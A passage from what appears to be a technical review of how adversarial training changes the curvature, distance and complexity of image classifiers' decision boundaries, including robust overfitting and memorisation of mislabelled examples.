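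For a circle of radius *r* around an image, the score difference can be written as $F(x) = r^2 - \|x\|^2$. On the circle, the gradient has length 2*r* and *H* is −2*I*, so the curvature is 2/(2*r*) = 1/*r*. A circle of radius 0.5 has curvature 2, one of radius 10 has curvature 0.1, and a straight line has curvature 0. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, positive curvature means the boundary curves round the image, as this circle does, and negative curvature means it curves away, as the same circle would for an image outside it. A saddle curves both ways, so its mean curvature can be zero even where it bends sharply.

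Paiton and colleagues derive the shape operator differently, by writing a patch of the boundary as the graph of a function, and they argue that earlier projection-based formulas are wrong. They tested this on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/*r*. Their method was accurate to within rounding error. The projection-based formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which does not divide ∇*F*∇*F*ᵀ by the squared length of the gradient, had an average error of about 150,000 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the correct curvature is 0.1.

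The formula above, which Poole and colleagues used in 2016, had an error of 0.01 on the same sphere, but only because the test included an extra zero among the principal curvatures. *S* has ten eigenvalues there, and the one for the direction across the boundary is always zero. The formula is correct without that zero, but counting it gives an average error of 0.1/10. The same calculation reproduces the error on every other sphere tested.

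Researchers also describe boundaries with three other quantities, none of which measures how much a boundary bends. To see this, suppose a classifier with a flat boundary gives the correct class the probability σ(*kz*), where *z* is the distance from the boundary, σ is the logistic function and *k* sets how quickly the classifier's confidence rises with distance.

Input-loss curvature, one of the measures that Dong and colleagues tested, is *k*²/4 at this boundary. It rises from 0.25 to 25 when *k* goes from 1 to 10, although the boundary stays flat and does not move. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) introduced boundary thickness, which is the distance, along a line from an image to an adversarial example, over which the difference between two class probabilities stays within a chosen range. With the paper's range of 0 to 0.75, thickness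 is 1.95/*k* here, so it shrinks tenfold for the same change in *k*.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) defines boundary variability as the probability that two networks from repeated runs of the same training disagree about an input. Lei and colleagues repeated each kind of training ten times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared the networks' predictions on artificially generated images, and found that adversarial training increased the variability. Two networks with straight boundaries can disagree often if those boundaries are in different positions, so adversarially trained boundaries may be flatter than standard ones and still differ more from run to run.

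### Farther away and flatter

Paiton and colleagues studied two architectures on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. They used an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained copy of each, with a training budget of 0.5, and measured all distances in the ℓ2 norm. For the curvature measurements they replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones, because a ReLU network's boundary has no curvature except where its flat pieces join. They chose 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they looked for nearby boundary points as follows:

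1. Find the shortest change to the image that makes the network misclassify it, keeping every pixel value within its valid range.
2. Find the shortest such change at right angles to the one already found.
3. Repeat until there are 50 changes, each at right angles to all the others.
4. Draw 100 random directions from the space that these changes span, and search along each one for the boundary.

An optimiser only approximates the shortest change, so the distances are upper limits. Paiton and colleagues report the ResNet-50s' accuracy at several perturbation lengths. Dividing those figures by the accuracy without perturbation, 95.25% for the ordinary network and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one, gives the share of the 100 images whose boundary lies farther away than each length:

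| Distance | Ordinary, nearest direction | Adversarial, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 95% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 88% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 0% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 19% |

Adversarial training increased the distance from a typical image to the nearest boundary point from a little over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. The ordinary network's boundary was close in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, it lay within 0.25 of 89 out of 100 images. In both networks, the distance grew slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and it mostly changed smoothly from one direction to another. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from isolated spikes in the boundary.

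They measured curvature for 50 of the images, at the boundary points in the first ten directions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a flatter boundary than the ordinary network, both at these points and at boundary points between pairs of test images. The difference was greater near the images. All the boundary points had curvatures of both signs, but the ordinary network's mean curvature near an image tended to be negative, so on average its boundary curved away from the image.

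Both networks' boundaries bent more within the space of the ten nearest directions than within randomly chosen spaces, and the effect of adversarial training was clearer there. A smaller check on the WideResNets, with ten images and eight directions, gave largely the same results. The training method affected the boundary much more than the architecture did.

The boundary's distance from an image limits how tightly it can curve around that image. If the nearest boundary point is at distance *d*, no principal curvature there can be greater than 1/*d*, because a more tightly curved boundary would have other points closer to the image. The limit is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 2 at a distance of 0.5. Moving the boundary away therefore accounts for some of the flattening, but it cannot explain all of it, because negative curvature has no such limit and the ordinary network's curvature was mostly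 negative.

### The earlier evidence from the loss

The result had a well-known forerunner in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took ordinary trained ResNet-18s and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They started from trained networks to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. Afterwards, the boundaries were flatter and more regular in cross-sections of the input space, taken along planes containing the direction across the boundary and one random direction.

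Their numerical measurements are of the loss. At 100 random test images, they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. A few eigenvalues were large before the extra training and much smaller afterwards. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under a one-step attack but 0.2% under a 20-step PGD attack. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. This fits a more nearly linear loss, where one straight step reaches almost the same point as twenty small ones.

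Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also explain why low curvature should help. Suppose that the loss near an image is well approximated by a quadratic function with gradient *g* and largest curvature ν, and that the network misclassifies the image once the loss has risen by *c*. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest change that fools the network has length

$$\|r^*\| = \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

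With ‖*g*‖ and *c* both equal to 1, the length is about 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.73 when ν is 1 and 0.36 when ν is 10. Upward curvature makes the loss rise faster than its initial slope suggests, so an attacker reaches the threshold over a shorter distance. The alignment condition roughly holds for their CIFAR-10 network after the extra training, when the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature was 0.90. Before that training, the cosine was 0.43, and for two random directions it would be about 0.02.

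The formula compares networks with the same gradient and the same *c*, but training changes both. Loss curvature also depends on confidence, as in the flat example. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) observed this with 30 training points in a plane, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. Late in ordinary training, the network's growing confidence lowered the loss curvature at those points while the boundary hardly moved. The eigenvalues alone are therefore weak evidence about the boundary, but the cross-sections and Paiton and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, treats flatness as a general property of robust networks, partly because penalising curvature directly also makes a network more robust.

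### Can a flatter boundary also be more complex?

These findings seem to contradict the argument of Mądry and colleagues, and of Kienitz and colleagues, that robustness needs a more complex boundary.

The comparison is difficult partly because papers use "simple" and "complex" in different senses. Yang and colleagues call the boundaries of ordinary networks simple but thin, though such boundaries could still be sharply curved. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) call a classifier simple if it has few output classes. They found that a network trained to tell one CIFAR-10 class from all the others was harder to attack than one that also had to distinguish the others, even when they counted only attacks that moved an image into or out of that one class. This result is about the task and doesn't establish the shape of the boundary.

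A more substantial answer is that the geometric argument concerns the least bending that will do, and ordinary training need not produce the least. In the earlier example with class A at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and class B at (0, 0.4), a straight line at height 0.2 separates the points. So does the wavy line

$$y = 0.2 + 0.05 \sin(20x)$$

The wavy boundary's curvature reaches 20 at the crests, and the boundary turns back and forth through more than 1,000 degrees in total between the two A points. A boundary that is robust up to a budget of 0.4 must turn through 52 degrees, but it can do so along the edge of B's disc, where the curvature is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The robust boundary is more complex than the simplest accurate one but much flatter than the wavy one.

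Ordinary networks may well have such unnecessary bends. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues removed much of the curvature with 20 epochs of further training, which would be surprising if the original bends had been essential. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reports that very small shifts of the training images in some directions can completely change the boundary in others. A boundary that sensitive probably has many features that correct classification of the images does not require. However, Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 was 4.4 points more accurate on clean images than its adversarially trained counterpart. Some of its extra curvature may be responsible for that added accuracy, so comparing the two networks does not show how much of the bending is unnecessary.

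A boundary can also be flat near every image and still wind between them. In the chequerboard classifier described earlier, each data point is at the centre of a unit square, so the nearest boundary points are the midpoints of the square's sides, where the curvature is zero. The slanted line that separates the same points also has zero curvature. Measuring curvature at the nearest boundary points therefore cannot distinguish the two boundaries, because all the chequerboard's complexity is in its corners.

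Paiton and colleagues found some evidence against this possibility. They also found less curvature after adversarial training at boundary points between pairs of test images, which need not be the points nearest to either image. But they sampled only a small part of a very large surface, and they measured the boundary between two classes at a time, so their measurements exclude the corners that the full boundary has where three classes meet.

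More classes seem to meet near an image after adversarial training. Among the 50 nearest directions, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a more even mixture of wrong classes than the standard one for eight of the ten original classes. For deer, the entropy of this mixture rose from 1.41 to 1.98. With the WideResNet, entropy rose for six classes. Each stretch of boundary could therefore be flatter while more stretches meet around an image. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversarially trained network's directions extend farther from the image and so pass through a larger region.

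Enlarging a shape eightfold divides its curvature by eight but makes it no less complex, because it still has the same number of twists. A boundary that completely enclosed a memorised image at a distance of 0.5 would have a curvature of only 2, a tenth of that at the crests of the wavy line. Low curvature is therefore compatible with the enclosure that the memorisation hypothesis describes.

### Which images the measurements leave out

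The choice of images is perhaps the most serious limitation. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training flattens the boundary near training images in particular, but they examined test images, which a network cannot have memorised unless they were also in its training data. They also kept only images that the networks classified correctly, which excludes many of the hardest. The memorised images that Lee and colleagues identified were all hard training images.

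The boundary behaves differently near images that a network gets wrong. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the distance from images to the boundary throughout training. With adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance stayed fairly high, but for misclassified test images it started much smaller and kept falling. They suggest that training moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct the errors. An average over correctly classified images can therefore miss a different trend among misclassified ones, although this result concerns the distance to the boundary, not its curvature.

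In ordinary training, loss curvature is greatest around the images that networks tend to memorise. Garg and colleagues averaged each training image's loss curvature over all epochs and compared the result with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. The cosine similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures overstate the agreement somewhat, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers also have a cosine similarity well above zero (about 0.5 if the values are exponentially distributed).

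In a second, more convincing experiment, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were given wrong labels and a network was trained until it fitted them all. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher average curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 97% of the time. With 10% wrong labels, the figure was 93%. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) develops a theory to explain the connection.

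If adversarially trained networks follow the same pattern, their sharpest bends would be around a minority of training images, and a sample of 50 correctly classified test images would miss them. This is a conjecture, because Garg and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and measured the curvature of the loss, which can be high near a flat boundary. The link between curvature and memorisation may also fail for individual images in other kinds of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that in diffusion models, which generate images, average curvature indicates how much a model has memorised, but the curvature at one training image poorly predicts how often the model copies it.

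### Two finished networks and one training run

Even a complete map of both boundaries would not test the second link of the hypothesis, which concerns a change within one adversarial training run. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the same network before and after adversarial training, but it began as an ordinary network, so they measured the effect of switching to adversarial examples rather than of training on them for too long. Paiton and colleagues used an ℓ2 perturbation budget, under which Rice and colleagues had found only mild robust overfitting.

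In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output. More sharply curved activation functions gave greater input curvature on test images. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust test accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the most curved function, LiSHT, and by 0.5 points with the least curved, SiLU. Higher curvature therefore went with more overfitting among these networks, whereas comparing adversarial with ordinary training might suggest the opposite.

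But the LiSHT network also reached 92.3% robust accuracy on its training images, compared with 56.2% for the SiLU network. It had memorised far more, so comparing the two networks cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of fitting the training set more closely. Separating them would require measuring the boundary of one adversarially trained network before and after the learning-rate cut, both around the training images it memorises between the two measurements and around the test images it stops classifying robustly.

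## How boundary complexity changes during training

Under the memorisation hypothesis, the boundary in a typical run of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 should become more complex after the first learning-rate cut, when Lee and colleagues saw the network begin to fit hard images and lose robust test accuracy. The growth should occur mainly around the hard training images, with little change around the easy ones, which the network fitted long before. If the boundary only moves closer to test images without bending more anywhere, the second link of the hypothesis fails.

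No known study has tracked an image classifier's decision boundary through robust overfitting, so there is no direct evidence for or against growth in its complexity. Paiton and colleagues showed how to measure boundary curvature in CIFAR-10 networks, but applied the method only after training. Other researchers have tracked related quantities during training, such as the number of boundary pieces in toy problems and the curvature of the loss on images.

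Even measuring curvature directly could mislead researchers if they did so at only two checkpoints, because a pocket of boundary around a memorised image becomes flatter as it widens during training. Counting boundary pieces avoids this problem.

### Counting boundary pieces exactly

Earlier methods gave only an upper limit on the number of flat pieces in the boundary of a ReLU network. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, by Paweł Piwek, Adam Klukowski and Tianyang Hu, introduces a way to compute the number exactly. In outline, the method has three steps for a network whose single output *f* is positive for one class and negative for the other.

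1. Write *f* as *P* − *N*, where *P* and *N* are each the maximum of a list of linear functions. A ReLU unit keeps this form, because $\max(0, P - N) = \max(P, N) - N$. A weighted sum also keeps it, provided that *P* and *N* swap places wherever a weight is negative. The two lists can therefore grow layer by layer from the input to the output.
2. Look for the inputs where *P* = *N*, which form the boundary. On each flat piece, one function from *P*'s list equals one from *N*'s list, and no other function in either list is larger.
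3. To find these pairs, turn every function $a \cdot x + b$ into the point $(a, b)$ and take the upper surface of the convex hull of all the points. Two functions that are jointly the largest somewhere share an edge of this surface. The number of edges that join a point from *P* to a point from *N* is the number of boundary pieces.

For example, let $f(x, y) = y - |x|$, whose decision boundary $f = 0$ is a V. Then *P* contains only the function *y*, and *N* contains *x* and −*x*. The three corresponding points, (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), form a triangle. The two edges that join *P* to *N* correspond to the arms of the V. The third edge joins *x* to −*x* and corresponds to the vertical line below the tip, where the slope of *f* changes but the predicted class does not.

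The method is too slow for image classifiers. To add two maxima, it has to add every function in one list to every function in the other, so two lists of 100 can produce a list of 10,000. The amount of computation rises steeply with the depth of the network and the dimension of the input, so Piwek and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane.

### What happened on the spirals

In the harder test, the two classes formed spirals, and each network had two hidden layers of 30 units. Some networks trained normally, some on points with random noise added, and some on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. The adversarial budget was 0.01, roughly the margin between the classes. The table gives averages over ten runs. A linear region is a part of the input space in which the network acts as one linear function.

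| Spiral networks | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Sum of squared weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 2,432 | 20 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary training | 377 | 1,915 | 283 | 93.60% |
| Training with random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 322 | 99.15% |
| Adversarial training | 259 | 1,241 | 356 | 99.35% |

During training, the number of boundary pieces typically rose, then fell, and then settled. The weights and the number of linear regions followed a similar pattern but peaked earlier, and the gaps between the peaks were wider in adversarial training and in training with noise. Because the boundary settled last, it could still be changing after the weights appeared to have stopped.

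The final figures also show that the number of linear regions and the size of the weights are poor substitutes for the boundary count. Adversarial training nearly tripled the number of boundary pieces while halving the number of linear regions. Of the three kinds of training, it produced the largest weights but the fewest boundary pieces. The differences were smaller in an easier problem, a three-by-three grid of Gaussian clouds, where the boundary count rose from 29 to 43 with ordinary training and to 36 with adversarial training.

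Weight decay changed the course of training considerably. In an ordinary run without it, the numbers of boundary pieces and linear regions levelled off early and hardly changed once the network had fitted its training data, although the weights kept growing. Piwek and colleagues found the effect of weight decay surprising, because shrinking a network's weights should not by itself rearrange its pieces. For instance, halving the weights and bias of the last layer halves *f* everywhere but does not move the boundary. Weight decay must therefore have led training to different solutions. If it also simplifies the boundaries of image classifiers, this is not enough to prevent robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues still saw with their best ℓ2 penalty.

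On the spirals, the boundary's complexity was falling or had levelled off by the end of adversarial training, whereas the memorisation hypothesis predicts late growth. This hardly refutes the hypothesis, because no robust overfitting was reported for such growth to explain. The adversarially trained networks were more accurate on test points than the ordinary ones, the reverse of the usual result on images. Piwek and colleagues also measured robustness with random noise, which would probably miss a late decline in robustness to adversarial attacks.

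Memorisation is also less necessary for the spirals than for photographs. In one example, each class had 300 training points in a small square, so most test points would have had a similar training point close by. Much of the early rise from 90 pieces must reflect learning the spiral, since a boundary made of straight segments needs many of them to follow a curve. The count also gives every piece equal weight, regardless of its length or distance from the data, so even a late increase would not show that the new pieces surrounded hard training points.

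### The loss surface during robust overfitting

The closest measurement on images comes from Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and followed the shape of the loss around the images. Their starting point is the usual approximation for the loss after a small perturbation δ:

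$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\,\delta_i \delta_j$$

Li and Spratling measured the slope of the loss by summing the absolute values of its first derivatives. They measured its curvature by summing the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over 2,000 images. Second derivatives miss some of the bending in a ReLU network, so they also checked the trend using a network with smooth units and a measure based only on first derivatives. Both checks showed the same trend.

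Li and Spratling found that the curvature of the loss increased during adversarial training. Researchers had already seen this in networks whose robustness collapses suddenly, but Li and Spratling believe they were the first to see it without such a collapse. After the first learning-rate cut, the slopes on training and validation images diverged, and the network became much more vulnerable on validation images than on training images.

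The increase started from a very low level. In a comparison using a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, the final loss curvature on test images was 0.117 with PGD-AT and 17.22 with ordinary training, about 150 times as high. Robust accuracy fell from 46.5% at the best checkpoint to 40.4% at the end of the PGD-AT run. An adversarially trained network's loss surface can therefore grow more curved while remaining far flatter than an ordinary network's, and the same may be true of its decision boundary.

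But these measurements are of the loss, and the same trends could appear even if the boundary neither moved nor bent. In the earlier example of a flat boundary, the probability of the correct class is σ(*kz*), where *z* is the distance to the boundary and *k* sets how quickly confidence rises with distance. The loss has slope $k(1 - \sigma(kz))$ and curvature $k^2 \sigma(kz)(1 - \sigma(kz))$. Suppose that a training image is at distance 1, a test image is at distance 0.1, and further training raises *k* from 1 to 4.

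| Image | Slope, *k* = 1 | Slope, *k* = 4 | Curvature, *k* = 1 | Curvature, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, distance 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Test, distance 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 3.84 |

The slopes diverge and the curvature rises, particularly for the test image, only because the classifier has become more confident. Networks fit their training images with growing confidence late in adversarial training, which probably explains part of the measured increase. Dividing by the gradient of the score difference, as Paiton and colleagues do, would remove that part.

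The cause of the rising curvature is uncertain too. Li and Spratling attribute at least part of it to weakening attacks. They found that the rise in loss from the training attack shrank throughout training relative to the rise from a stronger, 50-step attack. They then trained a robust network for one more epoch on perturbations weakened either by shrinking them or by reversing some of their signs. The weaker the perturbations, the more curved the loss became. In a separate test, attacks were less effective on networks with a more curved loss. Curvature and weak attacks may therefore reinforce each other, whether or not the network is memorising particular images. Li and Spratling averaged over images of all difficulties, so their results can't show whether the curvature grew most around the hard ones.

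*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that flatness in weight space also declines during robust overfitting. Flatness here describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, so this finding does not show how the shape of the decision boundary changes.

### Linear regions that move away from the data

In long runs of ordinary training, by contrast, the network becomes simpler near the data and more robust at the same time. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimated the density of linear regions around individual images. For each image, they took 25 random directions at right angles to one another and moved a short distance, usually 0.005, both ways along each. They passed these 50 points through the network and counted the units that were active for some and inactive for others. Each such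 unit puts a fold in the network's function close to the image.

The density usually fell at first, then rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. Robustness appeared during or after this second fall. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples began to resist PGD attacks after about 10,000 updates, and after 200,000 its robust accuracy almost equalled its clean accuracy. Patel and Montúfar reported similar results in 2025.

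Humayun and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits and computed every fold in a plane through three of the training images. Late in training, the folds remained but had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large linear regions around the images. If this made the boundary more complex, the network's robustness and boundary complexity grew together, which would count against the third link of the memorisation hypothesis. However, a fold adds a piece to the boundary only where the two cross, and Humayun and colleagues did not count the crossings. Folds that run alongside the boundary make the score change more steeply from one class to the other without bending the boundary.

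The late simplification also depends on the architecture. It disappeared or came much later with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals within a network to a common average and spread during training. In one ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, the density near the data rose for the whole run. ResNets normally include batch normalisation, so the late simplification may not occur in the networks that show robust overfitting.

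When the same researchers gave MNIST digits random labels, density rose for longer and fell later as the number of digits increased. This suggests that memorising examples keeps folds close to them. In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) studied an even simpler case. They scattered points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units for 50,000 epochs. The table shows the number of linear regions.

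| Random points | Before training | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,176 | 1,749 | 2,455 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,549 | 2,771 | 4,212 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,244 | 2,195 | 3,138 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,423 | 1,324 | 1,953 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 325 | 143 | 605 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 79 | 80 | 35 |

With up to 1,000 points, the network added linear regions throughout training. With 2,000 or more, its accuracy declined, and with 5,000 or more, it lost most of its regions. Complexity therefore grew most where the network could memorise the labels, as the second link would suggest. But these were ordinary networks with two-dimensional inputs, and linear regions differ from boundary pieces. On the spirals, the number of regions and the number of boundary pieces moved in opposite directions between the start and the end of training.

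Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer a theory of why fewer folds near the data should go with robustness. They add a little Gaussian noise to each unit's bias and define local complexity (LC) as the expected density of folds at a typical input. It is approximately

$$\text{LC} \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|\nabla z_i(x)\|_2 \; \rho_i(z_i(x)) \,\big]$$

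where $z_i(x)$ is the signal that reaches unit *i* before its bias, $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the noisy bias, and a unit counts only at inputs where it affects the output. A fold appears wherever the signal equals the bias, so a unit contributes most where its signal is steep and close to its threshold.

Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, which measures how steeply its output changes across the data. A network with few folds near the data therefore has a fairly flat output there, and a small perturbation changes its score only slightly. Whether the prediction stays the same also depends on how far the original score was from zero.

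### Sudden distortion in single-step training

Researchers have observed the boundary itself change during adversarial training on images, but in a different kind of failure called catastrophic overfitting. This can happen when a network is trained against FGSM, which takes much less compute than PGD-AT. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD falls to zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. The same happens on test images as on training images, so the network has overfitted to the weak attack rather than to particular examples.

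Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed such a collapse batch by batch. They used DeepFool, an attack that approximates the classifier as linear, moves the input to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. A linear classifier needs only one step, so they used the number of steps to estimate the boundary's complexity. The total length of the steps estimates the distance from the input to the boundary.

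A pre-activation ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 lost its robustness around epoch 13. When training was resumed from epoch 12 for four more epochs of 196 batches each, the network stayed robust for the first 140 batches. Between batches 140 and 392, the number of DeepFool steps needed to cross the boundary rose quickly, the boundary moved closer to the images, and PGD accuracy dropped to zero. After that, accuracy under FGSM perturbations was lowest at about 20% of the full perturbation length and recovered at greater lengths.

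The number of steps is an imperfect measure because DeepFool can also need many steps to reach a flat boundary. For example, if the score difference at distance *z* is *z*³, each step covers only a third of the remaining distance. The result for short perturbations is more convincing. If a network classifies an image correctly, misclassifies it at a fifth of the perturbation, and classifies it correctly again at the full length, a straight line has crossed the boundary of the correct class twice, which is impossible with a single flat boundary. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's cross-sections show the new stretch of boundary directly.

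Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee described the same pattern at about the same time and called it decision boundary distortion. According to Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, the three prevented it by searching for the shortest FGSM perturbation that fools the network on each image and training on that. If the attack always takes a full-length step, the network can still make errors at shorter distances.

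Robustness can also collapse without this distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network against a one-step version of DeepFool, which adjusts the length of its perturbation to each image. The network's accuracy against PGD began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The boundary moved closer to the images and DeepFool took more steps to reach it, but no new stretch of boundary appeared along the perturbation, and longer perturbations remained more harmful than shorter ones.

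### A boundary that shifts from epoch to epoch

A network can also lose robustness to particular perturbations because its boundary moves, even if the boundary doesn't grow more complex. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. They trained a small ReLU network with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 for 120 epochs, until it converged. The boundary after epoch 116 fitted the adversarial examples from that epoch but misclassified more of those from epoch 115 than the previous boundary had.

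Mahdi and colleagues describe this as forgetting. PGD-AT makes new adversarial examples every epoch and discards the old ones, so nothing in its loss directly preserves what the network learnt from them. Mahdi and colleagues plotted the boundaries without measuring their complexity, and the example does not show a lasting decline in robust test accuracy. But it does show why a low loss on the current perturbations is weak evidence of robust memorisation, which requires the network to classify every point in the ball correctly. To establish that a late change in the boundary reflects memorisation, researchers would have to run a new attack on each checkpoint and also test it on perturbations from earlier epochs.

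## How memorised examples could lower robust accuracy on new data

The last step in the memorisation hypothesis is that memorising training images lowers robust accuracy on new images. The simplest way this could happen is for a test image to lie close to a memorised one. Suppose a network gives one label to every point within a distance *r* of a training image, and a test image with a different label lies nearby. An attacker who can move the test image by up to ε can push it into this region if the two images are within *r* + ε of each other. If the network memorises only the training image itself, *r* is 0 and this distance is ε. Adversarial training makes the network memorise the whole ball of radius ε around the training image, so *r* is ε and the distance doubles to 2ε. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by about 10⁹²⁵, so adversarial training could in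 principle expose far more test images.

On the usual datasets it exposes none. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any test image and a training image with a different label, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images:

| Dataset | ε | Reach of a memorised ball (2ε) | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.110 |
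| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, a memorised region would have to extend 0.189 from its training image, about six times the budget, to make even the closest test image vulnerable. This also holds for mislabelled training images, because the distances use the dataset's labels, including the incorrect ones. Isolated memorised regions therefore can't explain why about 9% of test images lost their robustness late in Rice and colleagues' training run.

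Memorisation must harm robust accuracy on new data in another way. To fit the ball around one training example, a network may move a much longer stretch of the decision boundary than the ball requires, or change features that also determine its scores for many other images.

### When fitting wrong labels guarantees vulnerability

Wrong labels are a useful test case because a network can fit them only by memorising. Sanyal and colleagues prove that fitting them makes a classifier vulnerable under four conditions:

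- The data lie largely in *k* balls of radius ρ. Together the balls hold a share $c_1$ of the probability, and each holds at least $c_2/k$.
- All the points in a ball belong to the same class.
- Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others.
- The classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

If the number of training examples *m* satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{k}{\eta\, c_2}\,\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

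then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool the classifier on at least a share $c_1$ of new inputs. With this many examples, every ball very probably contains a mislabelled training point. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move a new input onto the mislabelled point.

For example, suppose that 100 equally likely balls contain all the data, 5% of the labels are wrong and δ is 1%. About 18,400 training examples are enough to make every new input vulnerable. The classifier may still be perfect on unperturbed inputs, since it can be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

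Image datasets are nowhere near dense enough for this argument. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the assumption about single-class balls and proved a similar result for any bounded distribution. They estimated that explaining the vulnerability seen on MNIST at a budget of 0.2 would take 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. (Dividing the input space into cubes of side 0.2 gives about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is just as unattainable.)

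A sharper proof would not make the argument work without further assumptions either. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal show that a classifier can fit 1.01^*d* training points, including those with wrong labels, while the share of new points open to attack shrinks to zero as *d* grows. With 3,072 dimensions, that is about 2 × 10¹³ training points. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the training points. Memorising a whole ball around each training point would do little more harm here, because two random points on such a sphere are nearly always about 1.4 apart, and the reach of a ball is less than 0.5 for the perturbation budgets in the proof.

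Yet networks trained on only 50,000 partly mislabelled images become vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. They illustrate it with data on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier fits each mislabelled point with a tiny interval on the line. Another uses a T-shaped region, with a narrow stem that meets the line at the mislabelled point and a wide head just above the line. An attacker can push any point on the line under the head upwards into it.

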